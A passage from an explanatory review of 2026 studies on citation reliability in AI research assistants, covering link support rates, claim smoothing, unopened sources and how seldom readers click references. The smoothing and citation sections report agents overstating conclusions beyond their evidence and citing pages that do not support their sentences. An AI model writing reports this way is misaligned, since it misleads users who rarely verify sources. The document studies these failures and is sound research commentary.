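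The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives it as 130, but no whole number of successes out of 130 produces rates such as 83.3% or 96.7%. Those rates do fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls. The page supported the sentence in 79% of GPT-5.4's pairs with 2 calls, 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% with 2 calls to 58% with 150. Judging by the percentages, some of these samples were probably tiny (GPT-5.4's 79% could come from 14 pairs). But GPT-5.4's results for 10 and 150 calls seem to come from about 100 pairs each, which is too many for chance to explain the fall from 46% to 17%.

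More searching therefore seems to have opposite effects on the two tasks. On BrowseComp, extra steps make an agent more likely to find the answer. When an agent writes a report, extra steps give it more pages to keep track of, and Onweller and colleagues suggest that it starts to mix them up. Another possibility is that longer research leads to more ambitious claims, which are harder for any one page to support.

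Citations can be much more reliable in a narrow field. *MagTrace* (2026) is about tracing what scientific papers report on the magnetic order of materials. It scores citation integrity from 0 to 1, based on whether the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. A model without search scored 0.425, a model with a single search 0.812, and the full agent 0.867. When the judge could read a cited paper's abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of cases without search, 5% with a single search and 7% with the full agent. When a citation failed after a search, the abstract more often didn't address the claim at all.

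### Support in the wrong place

In September 2026, Amani and colleagues asked where the support was for each claim in an assistant's answer. They broke answers into single claims and checked the citation directly after each claim, then the answer's other citations, and then the pages the search had returned but the assistant hadn't cited. They did this for donated conversations and for newer models they ran themselves, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

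The citation directly after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the platform and setting. Some of the other claims had support elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the assistant never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the assistant found.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues, because Amani and colleagues count every claim in an answer, while Onweller and colleagues count only sentences to which the program could assign a link. An assistant that cites rarely but accurately would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

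The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93% of 30 examples, but the annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time. After correcting for chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap this large between raw and corrected agreement can occur when nearly all the examples have the same label, and a judge can then score 93% even if it is poor at telling the labels apart.

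A claim without support can still be true. Amani and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of claims from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when no page did. DeepSeek's averages were much closer, at 4.17 and 3.92. The unsupported claims presumably came from the models' memory, which is often right. The ratings may exaggerate the difference, because a true claim with few sources is harder for the rating model to confirm.

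Invented addresses, once a notorious fault of chatbots, were rare. They made up only about 1% to 2% of citations.

### Claim smoothing

A report can also mislead even when every citation in it seems to check out. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

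One example is an October 2026 report on how an AI system can keep what it has learned while it learns new tasks. It concluded that the system should protect its old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way and never freeze any of it permanently. Some of the cited papers supported soft protection, but others reported good results from freezing parts of a system. A reader who opened only the supporting papers would miss this conflicting evidence.

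To detect this, Singha Roy and colleagues extract a report's main conclusions and run two agents over all the documents it cites. One looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The method groups the evidence by topic so that only evidence on the same topic is compared, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They count a conclusion as materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or more. The table shows the results on one of four sets of questions, with 63 to 65 reports per system.

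| System | Materially smoothed (%) | Severely smoothed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 4 |
| QUEST | 55 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 6 |
| DR Tulu | 61 | 7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93 | 35 |

Human annotators would probably flag fewer claims than the judge. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and their scores were identical 58% of the time and within one point 96% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them about as often (56% and 93%). But this annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages, and the gap between Gemini and the others is far too large to depend on the exact cutoff.

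One cause is that the models seldom read the pages they cite. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Each model opened no pages for about two-thirds of its reports. Luna worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which are rarely long enough to include a study's limitations. Agents in *Needle in the Web* made a similar mistake when they chose a page based on its snippet.

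Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. Better searching alone will therefore leave much of the problem in place.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a related exaggeration in models' answers about whether anyone has already studied a research question. Although the models had the relevant papers available, independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. When the models checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Removing the claims that failed this self-check would have raised the share of correct claims from 32%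 to 64%.

### Comparison with source-finding scores

Few models have taken both kinds of test, and Onweller and colleagues tested none of the six systems in *Needle in the Web*. The closest comparison is with AutoResearchBench, where an agent has to find one paper from obscure details, and with FutureSearch's leaderboard, which averages scores on several kinds of research task. All the scores in the table were published in 2026.

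| Model | AutoResearchBench (%) | FutureSearch leaderboard | Linked page supports the sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 0.553 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9 | 0.478 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 0.351 (low effort) | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 0.548 | 76.8 |

The first three models are in the same order in every column, but two columns would put three models in the same order by chance one time in six, and Gemini and GPT-5.4 are practically tied on support. Opus 4.5 better shows how loosely leaderboard scores and support are connected. It has almost the same leaderboard score as Opus 4.6, but its links support its sentences far more often.

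The levels are also largely unrelated. Opus 4.6 found about 9.4% of the obscure papers, but more than half of the pages it linked supported the sentence, so the 9.4% is not the share of its statements that a user can trust.

Each kind of failure can occur without the other. A link to the Ostmere timetable after a sentence about passenger numbers would pass two of Onweller and colleagues' three checks but wouldn't support the sentence. An assistant that remembered the correct number but couldn't find the annual report would fail a source-finding test even though its statement was true.

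A source-finding score is most informative about requests in which the user already has a statement and asks where it comes from. The studies of finished answers are better evidence for ordinary reports.

### How often readers open the sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

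The 1% figure doesn't apply directly to research assistants, because many searches are trivial. Someone who wants a film's release date has little reason to check it. The study also counted only the first three sources of each overview. Since it wasn't an experiment, it can't show that the overviews caused people to click less.

People rarely click on references even when they are supposed to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they clearly did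 little checking.

Better displays of evidence may change what people think more than what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit drafts written by a language model, using a chatbot that answered questions about four papers on Mars exploration. In the ordinary version of the chatbot, clicking a citation showed the exact passage from the paper. The PaperTrail version also split the answers and papers into separate claims, and marked which claims in the answer lacked support and which claims from the papers the answer left out.

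Each researcher used both versions. Their trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary version and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they didn't edit the drafts more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the similarity between the draft and the final text was 0.73 with the ordinary version and 0.75 with PaperTrail.

More than half of the researchers complained that they had too little time. They had been told to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the chatbot was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Real deadlines may well make researchers depend on AI more too.

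The similarity score measures changed words, so it doesn't count the work of a careful reader who checks a correct sentence and leaves it unchanged. One participant asked the chatbot questions to verify the draft, then made no edits. On the other hand, Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded people who finished each task in under 10 minutes without using the tools, so the sample leaves out some of the least careful readers.

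The third premise therefore seems right for most casual use, and partly right even for experts in a hurry. It is wrong for someone with one important claim and a few minutes to check it.

Onweller and colleagues evaluated 2,159 sentence-link pairs for GPT-5.4, or about 17 per report if there were 130 reports and 72 if there were 30. At a minute per pair, checking a whole report would take about 17 to 72 minutes.

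### What a user can infer from an answer

An answer that gives a page and quotes a passage from it is the easiest to check, because the user can open the page and search for the passage. If the passage is there and states the claim, the page supports the claim, though the claim may still be false or come from somewhere else.

The user should also read the text around the passage, because a quotation can leave out a qualification, such as "under certain conditions" in the abstract of the propaganda study. If the passage isn't on the page, the page may have changed or the model may have made up the quotation, and in either case the user doesn't yet have a source.

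Some software copies the passage from the document itself, as the ordinary version in the NASA study did. The user can then be confident that the words are genuine, but still has to judge whether they support the claim.

In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, the page linked by a commercial model supported the sentence between 39% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. Knowing that the page is on the right topic tells a user little more about whether it supports the sentence. Assuming that every supporting page also counted as relevant, 51% of GPT-5.4's relevant pages supported the sentence, compared with 48% of all its pages. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 80% and 77%.

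The user therefore has to look for the specific fact, for example by searching the page for "182,000". If it isn't there, the user can try the other links in the answer, since Amani and colleagues found that support is often in a different citation or in a page the assistant didn't cite.

An answer of **"No source found"** may be a false abstention, especially if the assistant ran only one or two similar queries, and it is very weak evidence about whether the claim is true. The user can ask which queries the assistant ran and which pages it opened, then look in the obvious places it missed.
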